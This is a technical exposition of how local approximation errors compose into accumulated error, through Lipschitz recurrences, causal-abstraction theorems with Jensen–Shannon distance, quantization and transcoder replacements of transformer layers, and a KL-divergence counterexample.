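# When approximation errors add up across layers of abstraction

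## Two ways to stack approximations, and the arithmetic of their errors

An abstraction is a simpler model of a system, together with a map that links its variables to those of a more detailed model. For example, a complete physical description of the air in a room would list the position and velocity of every molecule. Temperature replaces this list with one number, and the map is the averaging that turns molecular speeds into degrees. Suppose a simple model of the room predicts 20.0 °C at noon, while a detailed simulation, after the same averaging, gives 20.4 °C. The simple model's error relative to the simulation is 0.4 °C, though the simulation may have its own error relative to the real room.

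Modellers rarely stop at one simplification. They stack approximations in two ways, and the literature calls both of them composition.

In a *chained abstraction*, someone simplifies a model M into M', then simplifies M' into M''. Each step covers the whole system. For the room, M might be the air-flow simulation, M' a model with one temperature for each corner, and M'' a model with a single temperature.

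A *componentwise replacement* replaces each part of a system with an approximation and keeps the connections between the parts. For example, a heating engineer writes a short formula for a boiler, a radiator and a room, and checks each formula against the part it describes. The engineer then feeds the output of one formula into the next, in the order heat flows through the real system, but has not yet compared the approximate system as a whole with the real one.

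The *local error* is the error of one step or part, measured by itself. The *accumulated error* is the difference between the original system and the final model after all steps or replacements. Local errors are usually much easier to check, but anyone who relies on the final model needs to know the accumulated error. They therefore need to know when the local errors bound the accumulated error, and whether that bound is their sum, the same constant for any number of steps, or a quantity that grows without limit as steps are added.

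### Chains of models

A chain needs very little mathematics. A *metric* is a distance d that is zero between identical things, is symmetric, and obeys the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Applied to three models, the inequality reads:

```
d(M, M'') ≤ d(M, M') + d(M', M'')
```

By the same argument, a chain of n steps with errors ε_1, …, ε_n ends at most ε_1 + … + ε_n from where it began. Ten simplifications that each shift the predicted temperature by at most 0.1 °C shift it by at most 1 °C in total. The total shift is smaller if some steps raise the prediction and others lower it.

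The inequality holds when the errors are distances between objects of the same kind, measured in the same way, but real chains often change the measure between layers. To add an error of one degree Celsius to an error of one degree Fahrenheit, for example, the modeller must first convert the Celsius error to 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit. Any change of variables raises the same issue. Let t be the map that translates the outputs of M' into the variables of M'', and let L be its *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which it can enlarge the distance between two inputs. An error of ε_1 in the variables of M' can grow to L·ε_1 in the variables of M'', so the accumulated error is at most L·ε_1 + ε_2. When L is at most 1, the plain sum ε_1 + ε_2 is still a valid bound, and mathematicians call the map *short*, or nonexpansive. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and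 a Category of Causal Models*, give a very small example where the plain sum fails. A map sends two points at distance 1 to two points at distance 2, so an error of 1 doubles even though the map only relabels the points.

Rischel and Weichwald study chains of causal models. A causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule (possibly involving chance) that produces the variable's value from the values of its direct causes. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), overrides the mechanism of X and sets X to x. In their running example, two air conditioners determine the noon reading T of a thermometer. An unusually high reading is normally evidence about how somebody set the air conditioners. But if somebody carries out do(T = t) by holding a lighter next to the thermometer, the same reading is no evidence about the air conditioners.

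A causal model contains a separate prediction for every intervention. An abstraction of it must translate measurements from the detailed model up to the simple one, and interventions from the simple model down to the detailed one. The error is the largest difference between the two models' predictions over all interventions. Rischel and Weichwald prove that, for a suitable distance between probability distributions, these errors add along a chain of abstractions.

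### Parts in series

Componentwise replacement takes more care, because each replacement part gets its input from other replacement parts. The engineer may have tested the radiator formula at the water temperatures that the real boiler delivers. If the boiler formula predicts water two degrees too hot, the radiator formula is used at a temperature where nobody tested it.

Write the original system as a series of parts f_0, f_1, …, f_(n−1). A state x_0 enters, and part l turns x_l into x_(l+1) = f_l(x_l). The replaced system starts from the same state, y_0 = x_0, and uses the replacements g_l, so that y_(l+1) = g_l(y_l). Let e_l be the distance between x_l and y_l, with e_0 = 0. After part l the two systems differ for two reasons. Their inputs already differed by e_l, and a map with Lipschitz constant L_l turns that difference into at most L_l·e_l. The replacement also adds a local error δ_l,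 the distance between the outputs of f_l and g_l for one and the same input. Together:

```
e_(l+1) ≤ L_l · e_l + δ_l
```

To unroll this, start at the beginning. The bound on e_1 is δ_0, the bound on e_2 is L_1·δ_0 + δ_1, and the bound on e_3 is L_2·L_1·δ_0 + L_2·δ_1 + δ_2. In general:

```
e_n ≤ δ_(n−1) + L_(n−1)·δ_(n−2) + … + L_(n−1)·…·L_2·L_1·δ_0
```

The accumulated error is at most the sum of the local errors, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later parts. If every constant is 1, the bound is again the plain sum.

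The recurrence turns up in many fields. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025), for instance, contains it for networks whose layers are piecewise polynomials. Euler's method is a particularly clean example from numerical analysis. It follows the solution of a differential equation by short straight steps, each with the slope at the current point. The lecture page *Error Analysis of the Euler Method* warns that the final error need not equal the sum of the errors of the steps, because a difference may grow or shrink between the step that caused it and the end of the calculation. For the page's equation y' = y with y(0) = 1, ten steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1 give 2.594, while the true value is 2.718, so the accumulated error is about 0.125. The ten local errors sum to only 0.082. The rest arises because the exact solution enlarges every difference by a factor of about 1.105 per step.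 If the slope depends on x alone, the exact solution leaves differences unchanged, and the errors of the steps add.

The functions being composed need not form a single chain. Kang and Gong (2020), in *Neural Network Approximations of Compositional Functions With Applications to Dynamical Systems*, consider any network of functions without loops, and call replacing one of the functions "node substitution". They assign each node a constant that measures how strongly the final output responds to a change in that node's value when the rest of the network computes as usual. If each replacement stays within ε_j of its original over the whole domain, the accumulated error is at most the sum, over the replaced nodes, of each node's constant times its ε_j.

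For parts in series, the constant of Kang and Gong can be much smaller than the product in the unrolled formula. For example, one part might double distances in one direction and halve them in another, and the next part might do the reverse. Each has Lipschitz constant 2, so the product is 4, yet together they leave every distance unchanged. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) includes the general rule that the constant of a composite is at most the product of the constants of its parts. It also includes the relaxation that a constant needs to hold only on the region of inputs under consideration, and that shrinking this region never raises the constant.

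### Where to measure the local error

The derivation above was vague about which "one and the same input" the local error refers to. There are two candidates, x_l and y_l, and the choice decides whose Lipschitz constant L_l is. Adding and subtracting f_l(y_l) gives:

```
f_l(x_l) − g_l(y_l) = [f_l(x_l) − f_l(y_l)] + [f_l(y_l) − g_l(y_l)]
```

Call this the disturbed-input split. The original part f_l carries the inherited error forward, so L_l is the constant of the original. The local error has to hold at y_l, an input that only the replaced system produces. Adding and subtracting g_l(x_l) gives the original-input split:

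```
f_l(x_l) − g_l(y_l) = [f_l(x_l) − g_l(x_l)] + [g_l(x_l) − g_l(y_l)]
```

Now one can measure δ_l on the states of the untouched system, which is convenient, but L_l has become the constant of the replacement.

It is a mistake to combine the local error at the original input with the original part's Lipschitz constant, because they come from different splits. Suppose the original part halves its input, so that its constant is 0.5, and the replacement agrees with it exactly at 1 but returns 5 at 1.01. If the original system delivers 1 to this part and the replaced system delivers 1.01, the local error at the original input is zero, and the mixed calculation gives an output error of at most 0.005. The true output error is 4.5. Both correct splits account for it, one through the local error at 1.01, which is about 4.5, and the other through the replacement's own Lipschitz constant, which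 is at least 450.

The splits also correspond to the order in which one swaps the parts. Kang and Gong's proof starts at the input end and replaces one node at a time, so the parts before the current one are already approximate and the parts after it are still original. This yields the disturbed-input split, and swapping from the output end backwards yields the original-input split. Either order turns a componentwise replacement into a chain of models, each differing from the last in a single part, and the triangle inequality bounds the total error by the sum of the errors at each step. Each ε in a chain is measured on the output of the whole model and so already includes any amplification by later parts, whereas in a componentwise replacement one measures δ at the part and has to account for the amplification separately.

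When a local error bound holds everywhere, the modeller can use whichever split gives the smaller total bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) studies programs that learn a model of their environment and plan ahead by applying it n times, feeding each prediction back in. It assumes that the model's one-step error is at most Δ for every state and action, measured by the Wasserstein metric, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The error after n steps is then at most Δ·(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)), where K is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the environment and the learned model. The proof derives a bound with each split and keeps the smaller. This bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so it can't be improved in general using only these quantities.

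### Twenty layers

Suppose a system has 20 layers, replacing any one of them causes a local error of δ = 0.01, and all Lipschitz constants equal L. The unrolled sum is then a geometric series, so the bound after n layers is δ·(1 − L^n)/(1 − L), or n·δ when L is exactly 1.

| L | Bound after 20 layers | Bound after 100 layers | Part of the 20-layer bound due to the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.00014 |
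| 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 1.2 | 1.87 | about 4.1 million | 0.32 |

With L = 0.8, the bound stays below δ/(1 − L) = 0.05 at any depth. Each layer removes a fifth of the inherited error and adds 0.01. These amounts would be equal at 0.05, so the bound rises towards that level more and more slowly. With L = 1, the bound is the sum of the local errors. With L = 1.2, it grows exponentially with depth, and twenty local errors of 0.01 allow a total error of almost 2. Only L differs between the three cases, so a table of the local errors would be identical in all of them.

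The constant also determines which layers should get the most accurate replacements. The first five layers account for about 61 per cent of the 20-layer bound at L = 1.2, while the last five account for about 68 per cent at L = 0.8.

These figures are worst cases, in which every new error points in the same direction as the existing error. If each new error were at right angles to the existing one, as is nearly true of independent random errors in many dimensions, their squared lengths would add instead of their lengths. Twenty errors of 0.01 with L = 1 would then total 0.01·√20, or about 0.045, less than a quarter of the worst-case bound.

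### From time steps to transformer layers

Control engineers mostly use this arithmetic to track errors over time. A *transition system* has a set of states, a set of inputs, a rule for which states may follow the current one under each input, and an observable output for each state. In a heated room, for example, the state is the temperature, the input is whether the heater is on or off, and the rule gives the temperature a minute later. An hour of operation is sixty copies of the same part in series, so a simplified rule replaces all sixty at once. A constant below 1 means that two identical rooms that start at different temperatures drift towards each other under the same heating and weather.

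In a language model the series runs through layers. A *transformer*, the usual architecture, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long vector of numbers, its activations. Each layer, or block, computes an update and adds it to the vector:

```
h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)
```

The update F_l consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. Every layer adds to the running vector h, called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a final map turns h into probabilities for the next token.

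Each layer adds its update F_l to the old vector, so if F_l has Lipschitz constant K, the whole layer has a constant of at most 1 + K. The old vector carries any difference through unchanged, and the update adds at most K times that difference. This estimate is never below 1, so the resulting error bound always grows with depth. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026) has a theorem of this kind for quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits and so replaces every layer with a rounded copy. The theorem uses the original-input split, with local errors computed from the states of the unrounded model and the constants K taken from the rounded blocks. The amplification is a product of factors 1 + K, and the bottom row of the table shows this case for K = 0.2.

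Actual errors in trained models can grow much more slowly. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer language model, to four bits and measured the difference between its residual stream and the original model's after each block. They did the same with a randomly initialized copy, whose weights had nearly the same rounding error. The difference at the last layer was 5.5 times larger in the random network. The error in a block's update combines the block's own rounding error with its response to the disturbed input. In the trained network, this error tended to point against the error already in the stream. Over the first 48 layers, this opposition cancelled about half of the squared error that the updates would otherwise have added. When Chen and colleagues removed it in blocks 17 to 48, the final relative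 error almost tripled. A bound of the form 1 + K does not reflect this effect, because a Lipschitz constant limits the size of a block's response but not its direction.

Rounding leaves a layer about as hard to understand as before, so researchers who want to know what a network computes use other replacements. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of active features, many of which correspond to concepts a person can recognise. An SAE inserted into the residual stream replaces an identity map, which returns its input unchanged and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The local error is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. A *transcoder* is a sparse network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it replaces a step of computation.

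In a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace all the MLPs in a language model with a CLT and call the result a *replacement model*. This is a componentwise replacement, but the simple recurrence does not quite fit it, because the replacement for a layer's MLP also depends on features from earlier layers. Restoring the recurrence requires including those earlier features in the state.

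Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs only on activations from the original model. When the replacement model runs, the CLT receives that model's own intermediate activations, which differ from anything in training, and they note that reconstruction errors can compound across layers. To study single prompts, they add error nodes, which hold exactly what the CLT missed. A reconstruction error from training belongs to the original-input split described above, so the constants that govern its growth are those of the layers with the transcoders in place, which the original network's smoothness does not determine. A training error is also an average, whereas the recurrence requires a δ that holds for the specific input.

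One could instead fit each replacement on the inputs it will actually receive. Some quantization methods feed a layer the disturbed input and choose its rounded weights so that its output matches the original layer's output on the original input. The layer then compensates for part of the error it inherits. According to *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026), this does not necessarily bring the whole network's output closer to the original. From the second layer on, the layers of a compensated and an uncompensated network receive different inputs, so comparing them on a common input does not show which network's output is closer to the original.

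## A theorem for causal models: the errors of successive simplifications add

In 2017, causal modellers proved that a chain of error-free steps is itself error-free. Rischel and Weichwald's theorem on imperfect steps came four years later, and the two proofs are similar in structure.

### Chains without error

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define when a simple causal model agrees perfectly with a detailed one. The modeller supplies a map τ, which turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, and a map ω, which does the same for the permitted interventions. The simple model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

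```
τ(distribution of the detailed model under i) = distribution of the simple model under ω(i)
```

So simulating the intervention in detail and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising the intervention and then running the simple model. The map ω must also reach every intervention on the simple model and preserve the order of interventions. If one intervention makes all the settings of another, and perhaps some more, its translation must make all the settings of the other's translation.

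*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The simple model keeps the advertisements, the total vote of each group and the winner. It is exact as long as interventions are permitted only on the advertisements. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes would have no clear counterpart in the simple model, because it doesn't fix any group's total.

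Someone could simplify this model again by dropping the group totals, which leaves only the advertisements and the winner. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that two exact steps always make one exact step. For any permitted intervention i on M, translating its outcomes with the first τ gives the predictions of M' under ω(i), because the first step is exact. Translating these with the second τ gives the predictions of M'' under the twice-translated intervention, because the second step is exact. The composite ω still reaches every intervention and preserves their order. Elsewhere in their paper, they use this lemma to show that a modeller may drop any number of variables on which nobody intervenes, by proving it for a single variable and repeating the step.

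However, exactness can hold between unrelated models. Beckers and Halpern take two arbitrary models, permit no interventions on either, and fix the background conditions so that each model has one certain outcome. If τ sends every state of either model to the certain outcome of the other, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even if one describes an election and the other a boiler. A chain of exact steps could therefore include an irrelevant model.

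Their remedy is the *uniform transformation*, which can be made exact for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background conditions by choosing a suitable distribution for the simple model. They show that this amounts to a map between the two models' background conditions under which the models agree case by case. Such maps can be applied one after the other, so uniform transformations compose too.

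Either kind of exactness is hard to achieve. Suppose variables X_1, …, X_n influence variables Y_1, …, Y_m linearly, and the simple model keeps only the average X and the average Y. If we may set the X's to any values, this model is exact only when every X_j has the same total effect on the Y's. If one X_j has a slightly larger effect, the averaged model is slightly wrong and the lemma no longer applies. Rubenstein and colleagues suggested that future work could require only approximate equality.

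### Maps for measurements and maps for interventions

Rischel and Weichwald did this for *finite interventional models*, which are causal models with finitely many variables, finitely many possible values for each, and no causal loops. Each variable's mechanism is a *kernel*, a table that gives a probability distribution over the variable's values for each combination of values of its direct causes. To predict the effect of an intervention, one fixes the chosen variables and samples each of the others from its mechanism once its causes have values. The prediction is also a kernel, which takes the chosen settings as input and gives a distribution over all the variables. To compose two kernels, one samples from the first and feeds the result to the second.

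A transformation from M to M' consists of a vertex map, measurement functions and intervention kernels. An example that both papers use shows the role of each. Low-density cholesterol (LDL) raises the risk of heart disease and high-density cholesterol (HDL) lowers it, but older models contained only their sum, total cholesterol (TC).

The *vertex map* assigns each variable of M to the variable of M' that absorbs it, here LDL and HDL to TC, and heart disease to itself. Every variable of M' must absorb at least one variable of M. A *measurement function* computes the value of each variable of M' from the variables it absorbs, so TC = LDL + HDL. The *intervention kernel* maps interventions on M' back to M. For do(TC = t), it gives a probability distribution over the settings of LDL and HDL that could be used to bring about that total. If doctors always use the same diet to raise total cholesterol,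 the kernel puts all its weight on the LDL and HDL levels that diet produces.

The kernel replaces the map ω of the exact theory. Under ω, a diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL may count as the same intervention on TC, and exactness then fails because their effects on the heart differ. One could forbid one of the diets, but a kernel can also represent one diet as more common than the other, which a plain list of permitted interventions can't do. Rischel and Weichwald adopt this idea from Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019).

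### The distance between two predictions

To compare two probability distributions p_0 and p_1, toss a fair coin and draw a sample from p_0 if it lands heads and from p_1 if it lands tails. An observer sees the sample but not the coin. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the amount of information, in bits, that the sample carries about the coin. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. With H for the entropy of a distribution in bits, the formula is

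```
JSD(p_0, p_1) = H((p_0 + p_1)/2) − (H(p_0) + H(p_1))/2
```

The *Jensen–Shannon distance* d is the square root of this number. The square root is needed because the divergence violates the triangle inequality. Suppose three forecasts put the chance of a hot day at 0, 50 and 100 per cent. The divergence from the middle forecast to either extreme is 0.31, while the divergence between the extremes is 1, more than 0.31 + 0.31. The corresponding distances of 0.56, 0.56 and 1 satisfy the inequality. For two kernels, d is the largest distance between their outputs on the same input, taken over all inputs.

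We can predict the effect of an intervention on the variables of M' in two ways. One is to apply the intervention to M' directly. The other is to draw a matching detailed intervention from the intervention kernel, run M under it, and apply the measurement functions to the result. The error of the transformation is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance between the two resulting distributions, over every set of variables in M' that somebody might intervene on and every choice of values for them. These sets include the empty set, so the error also covers predictions about the undisturbed system.

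This number depends on the intervention kernel. Suppose LDL and HDL have two levels each, and that in M the risk of heart disease is 60 per cent if only LDL is high and 20 per cent if only HDL is high, while in M' it is 40 per cent whenever exactly one of them is high. If the kernel always raises LDL, the detailed route gives 60 per cent and the other gives 40 per cent, a distance of 0.17. If the kernel raises LDL or HDL with equal probability, the detailed route also gives 40 per cent, and the error for this intervention is zero.

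That error of zero can be misleading because it averages over two diets with very different effects. The risk M' gives is wrong by 20 percentage points under either diet. Rischel and Weichwald expect a large error when one intervention on M' stands for such different detailed interventions, but here the averaging hides the difference. Beckers and Halpern made much the same complaint about exact transformations, where a convenient choice of distribution can hide a disagreement. A small error is a guarantee only for the mix of interventions in the kernel, so the error has to be recalculated if doctors change the mix.

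### The proof

Let f be a transformation from M to M', and g one from M' to M''. Write f↑ and g↑ for their measurement functions and f↓ and g↓ for their intervention kernels. Choose any set S of variables in M''. Let P'' be the kernel of predictions that M'' makes for interventions on S, let P' be the predictions of M' for interventions on the variables that S absorbs, and let P be the predictions of M for interventions on the variables that those absorb in turn. Reading compositions from right to left, the definitions give

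```
d(P'', g↑ P' g↓) ≤ error(g)
d(P',  f↑ P  f↓) ≤ error(f)
```

The composite transformation sends an intervention down through g↓ and f↓, runs M, and sends the result up through f↑ and g↑. Its error for S is therefore d(P'', g↑ f↑ P f↓ g↓).

The triangle inequality enters here. It lets us go by way of the middle model:

```
d(P'', g↑ f↑ P f↓ g↓) ≤ d(P'', g↑ P' g↓) + d(g↑ P' g↓, g↑ f↑ P f↓ g↓)
```

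The first term on the right is at most error(g). The other term compares two kernels that both start with g↓ and end with g↑, and that differ only in what stands between. Composing two kernels with the same further kernel never enlarges the distance between them, so we can strip off g↓ and g↑:

```
d(g↑ P' g↓, g↑ f↑ P f↓ g↓) ≤ d(P', f↑ P f↓) ≤ error(f)
```

The error of the composite for S is thus at most error(f) + error(g). Since S was arbitrary, the bound also holds for the worst S, which proves the theorem. Repeating the argument shows that the error of a chain of n steps is at most the sum of the n errors.

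The coin shows why composition never increases the distance. Suppose the observer sees the sample only after it passes through g↑. Processing can destroy information about the coin but can't create any, so the divergence can't increase.

The kernel g↓ acts at the other end and picks a random input for the two kernels being compared. An observer who is told which input it picked knows at least as much as one who isn't. Even then, the observer learns at most the divergence for the worst input from the sample, and the distance between two kernels is already defined by the worst input. Every measurement function and every intervention kernel is therefore short, so the modeller has no Lipschitz constants to check.

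The proof also depends on taking the error over all sets of variables. An intervention on one variable of M'' can be an intervention on five variables of M' at once. A value of error(f) measured only with single-variable interventions on M' would not cover this case.

Rischel and Weichwald calculate the errors for an example with two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, and a thermometer with 100 possible readings. M' removes the influence of one air conditioner on the temperature, and M'' removes the influence of the other as well. The errors of the two steps are 0.20 and 0.22. The error of going from M to M'' is 0.37, a little below their sum of 0.42. These figures use natural logarithms; in bits, where the largest possible distance is 1, they are about 0.24, 0.26 and 0.45.

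No distance exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once the errors sum to 1, as they do after ten steps with an error of 0.1 each. Errors of this size are very hard to notice in a small sample, because a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a divergence of only 0.01 bits. Measured in bits, the bound for n steps with equal errors grows in proportion to n².

### Replacing mechanisms one by one

The theorem is about chained abstractions, but the lemma behind it also covers componentwise replacement. For any kernels that fit together, Rischel and Weichwald prove that

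```
d(f_1 ∘ g_1, f_2 ∘ g_2) ≤ d(f_1, f_2) + d(g_1, g_2)
```

Suppose we keep all the variables and arrows of a causal model but replace each mechanism with an approximation. We compute a prediction by sampling the variables one after another, so the prediction is a composition of kernels, one per mechanism. Each kernel passes on the values already sampled and adds a new one, so the original kernel and its replacement differ by exactly the distance between the two mechanisms. Applying the inequality once per mechanism shows that the two models' predictions differ by at most the sum of these distances. A variable set by an intervention adds nothing to the sum, because both models give it the same value.

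This is the case of the recurrence for parts in series in which no part amplifies the error it inherits. However, a mechanism's local error must be its largest error over all combinations of values of its causes, including combinations the original system almost never produces.

The Jensen–Shannon distance also ignores how far apart two values are. If two models predict readings of 20 and 21 degrees with certainty, the distance between their predictions is 1, just as it would be for 20 and 90 degrees. Between deterministic mechanisms, every local error is therefore either 0 or 1, and a single error of 1 makes the bound uninformative. Neural networks usually compute their activations deterministically, so the theorem offers almost no help to someone who replaces a network's layers with close approximations. They would need a distance that is smaller for closer values, and the bound would then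 include Lipschitz constants again.

### Which other distances would serve

Rischel and Weichwald point out that their argument needs only a distance that is zero between a kernel and itself, obeys the triangle inequality, and does not grow under composition. Any other distance with these properties could replace the Jensen–Shannon distance and give the same theorem.

The distance need not be symmetric, because the proof always puts the simpler model's prediction in the same position. An asymmetric distance can be more natural, since ruling out something that then happens may be a worse mistake than giving some probability to something that doesn't. But asymmetric measures often lack a triangle inequality, and the best-known one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, allows two tiny errors to combine into an arbitrarily large one.

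The triangle inequality can also hold in a modified form, in which the distances obey it only after one raises them to a power p:

```
d(a, c)^p ≤ d(a, b)^p + d(b, c)^p
```

For a chain with errors ε_1, …, ε_n, the bound is then (ε_1^p + … + ε_n^p)^(1/p). If all n errors equal ε, this is n^(1/p)·ε. The ordinary inequality has p = 1 and gives n·ε. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, used without the square root, satisfies the inequality with p = 1/2, which gives n²·ε. This bound grows faster than the sum of the errors, but the modeller can still calculate it from the errors of the steps, which Rischel and Weichwald consider the essential requirement.

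Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had earlier measured the error of an abstraction with a metric on the outcomes themselves, so that 20 and 21 degrees can count as close. In the theorem's terms, this amounts to using the Wasserstein metric. The errors of a chain then add if every map between the spaces is short, which the modeller has to ensure.

Rischel and Weichwald object to choosing a metric for two reasons. The modeller has to decide how much differences in a newly invented variable matter before knowing whether the variable is any good. And a modeller who knows enough about the intended use to choose a metric could simply test the model on that use. These objections are strongest when nobody yet knows what the model is for. In engineering, a metric is usually easy to choose. An error of a tenth of a degree is harmless and an error of ten degrees isn't, but the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores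 the size of the error.

### From a reference model to reality

So far, every error has been relative to another model. A chain may start from the best available simulation of a room, but its users care about the real room. Rischel and Weichwald use a two-player game to extend the bound to errors relative to reality.

Player A chooses an intervention and shows it to player B. Player A then secretly tosses a fair coin. On one side of the coin, A carries out the intervention in the real world and measures the variables. On the other, A samples the variables from the model's prediction. B sees the values and states a probability p that they are real. If they are, B scores 1 + log₂ p, and otherwise B scores 1 + log₂(1 − p). (The published formula has minus signs in front of the logarithms. These would reward wrong answers, and the optimum that Rischel and Weichwald state requires plus signs.)

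A player B who always answers one half scores 0, and one who is always certain and right scores 1. B does best by stating the true conditional probability, and the expected score is then the Jensen–Shannon divergence between reality and the model. The harder it is to tell the model from the world, the lower B's best score. Let e(M) be this best expected score for the intervention that helps B most. For a transformation f from M to M', the bound becomes

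```
√e(M') ≤ √e(M) + error(f)
```

For example, suppose B can score at most 0.01 against the reference model and the error of f is 0.2. Then we know without running a new experiment that √e(M') is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so B can score at most 0.09 against the simpler model.

Rischel and Weichwald make clear that this extension is less rigorous than the theorem. It concerns *implemented* models, which they define informally as models that come with a procedure for measuring each variable and a physical way to carry out each intervention. Carrying out an intervention in M' must have "the same effect" as drawing a detailed intervention from the kernel and carrying it out in M, but they do not formally define "the same effect". They also assume that the random draw does not interfere with the experiment, though a patient who learns that a lottery chose their diet might well eat differently.

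They therefore say only that one might expect the inequality to hold for reality. They can state it precisely when a mathematical model takes the place of reality. If M describes the world with an error of at most ε, any model M' obtained from M by a transformation f has an error of at most error(f) + ε. Applying this to the real world also requires assuming that the results of repeating an intervention under the same conditions all come from one stable distribution.

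Measuring e(M) is also difficult in practice. In the air conditioner example, each of the three variables can be left alone or set to one of 100 values, so there are 101³ (just over a million) possible interventions, and the bound refers to the worst of them. A human or program in the role of B may also overlook a pattern that a better player would exploit. Even with unlimited trials, an actual player's average score is only a lower limit on e(M), so it can show that the model is poor but not that it is good.

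### Abstractions as natural transformations

The theorem covers only one of several definitions of abstraction. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, reviews a number of them, including those of Rubenstein, of Beckers and Halpern, and of Rischel and Weichwald. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring many of these definitions under one scheme.

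They distinguish a model from its *queries*, the questions that people use it to answer. One query might ask for the distribution of heart disease given a setting of total cholesterol. An abstraction has maps τ from detailed values to simple ones, and it pairs each query Q_H on the simple, high-level model with at least one query Q_L on the detailed, low-level one. For each pair it requires

```
Q_H ∘ τ = τ ∘ Q_L
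```

Translating the inputs and then answering the simple query must give the same result as answering the detailed query and then translating the outputs. In category theory, the mathematics of composable processes, a family of maps that satisfies all these equations is called a *natural transformation*.

Lorenz and Tull find that the existing definitions differ mainly in which queries they pair and in which direction. In a *downward abstraction*, each high-level query maps to a low-level one, as "intervene on TC" maps to "intervene on LDL and HDL". In an *upward abstraction*, particular low-level interventions, including the values they set, map to high-level ones. Rubenstein and colleagues' exact transformations are upward abstractions. Beckers and Halpern's strictest notion, in which each high-level variable summarises its own separate group of low-level variables, is a downward one.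 The scheme also covers a kind of test in which researchers set part of a neural network to the values it would have had on a different input.

Both kinds of abstraction compose, so a single short argument replaces several earlier ones. Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stricter notion in which the equations must hold for the individual mechanisms as well as for the queries. Each mechanism of the simple model then corresponds to a small network of detailed mechanisms. Englberger and Dhami (2025) independently arrived at the idea of using natural transformations in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*. According to Lorenz and Tull, the definition in that paper, once corrected, is this stricter notion.

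The composition result of Lorenz and Tull is exact. It assumes that the equations of both steps hold perfectly, and for the behaviour of errors under composition they refer to Rischel and Weichwald. But the properties used in the proof above are enough to add errors in the new scheme too, at least for models whose queries are kernels between finite sets. Let τ translate from the detailed model to a middle model with query Q_M, and let τ' translate from there to the simple model. Suppose that the equation for τ fails by at most ε and the equation for τ' by at most ε'. Then

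```
d(Q_H τ' τ, τ' τ Q_L) ≤ d(Q_H τ' τ, τ' Q_M τ) + d(τ' Q_M τ, τ' τ Q_L)
                      ≤ d(Q_H τ', τ' Q_M) + d(Q_M τ, τ Q_L)
                      ≤ ε' + ε
```

The first line is the triangle inequality. The next line removes a τ on the right of one term and a τ' on the left of the other, which is valid because composition never increases the distance. Lorenz and Tull also apply their scheme to quantum circuits, where the same argument would need a distance between quantum processes with these two properties.

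## Counterexamples: small errors at each step, a large error overall

The additive theorem for causal models assumes that the distance obeys the triangle inequality, that it never grows under composition, and that error is measured as the maximum over all interventions. If any of these conditions fails, every step of a chain can have a small error while the final model is far from the original.

### Two air conditioners

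Rischel and Weichwald use their model of two air conditioners, A_1 and A_2, and a thermometer reading T to show that a very common measure of error can mislead. All three variables take values from 1 to 100. When nobody intervenes, the two settings are independent and all values are equally likely. In the detailed model M, the probability of a reading n is proportional to

- 1/n² if both air conditioners are at 100,
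- 1/n³ if only A_1 is at 100,
- 1/100^n if A_1 is at any other setting.

The simpler model M' drops the arrow from A_2 to T and, for each value of A_1, predicts the distribution of T averaged over A_2. Because A_2 equals 100 one time in a hundred, M' predicts a mixture of 1 per cent of the 1/n² distribution and 99 per cent of the 1/n³ distribution when A_1 = 100. M'' also drops the arrow from A_1, so it always predicts the same mixture of 1 per cent of what M' predicts for A_1 = 100 and 99 per cent of the 1/100^n distribution.

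Now suppose somebody sets both air conditioners to 100. The definitions give these predictions:

| Reading | M | M' | M'' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 83.0% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 10.4% | 1.08% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 3.1% | 0.041% |
| 4 or more | 16.8% | 3.5% | 0.035% |

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares a reference distribution p with an approximation q. It is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

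```
KL(p | q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )
```

The KL divergence is 0.22 from M to M' and 0.39 from M' to M''. If KL divergence satisfied the triangle inequality, it would be at most 0.61 from M to M'', but it is 1.52.

Recalculating from the stated distributions confirms all three figures. Rischel and Weichwald also write that M'' predicts a reading above 1 in only 0.01 per cent of cases, but their definitions give 1.16 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent in M. They may have printed a proportion of 0.01 as a percentage, but this doesn't affect the argument.

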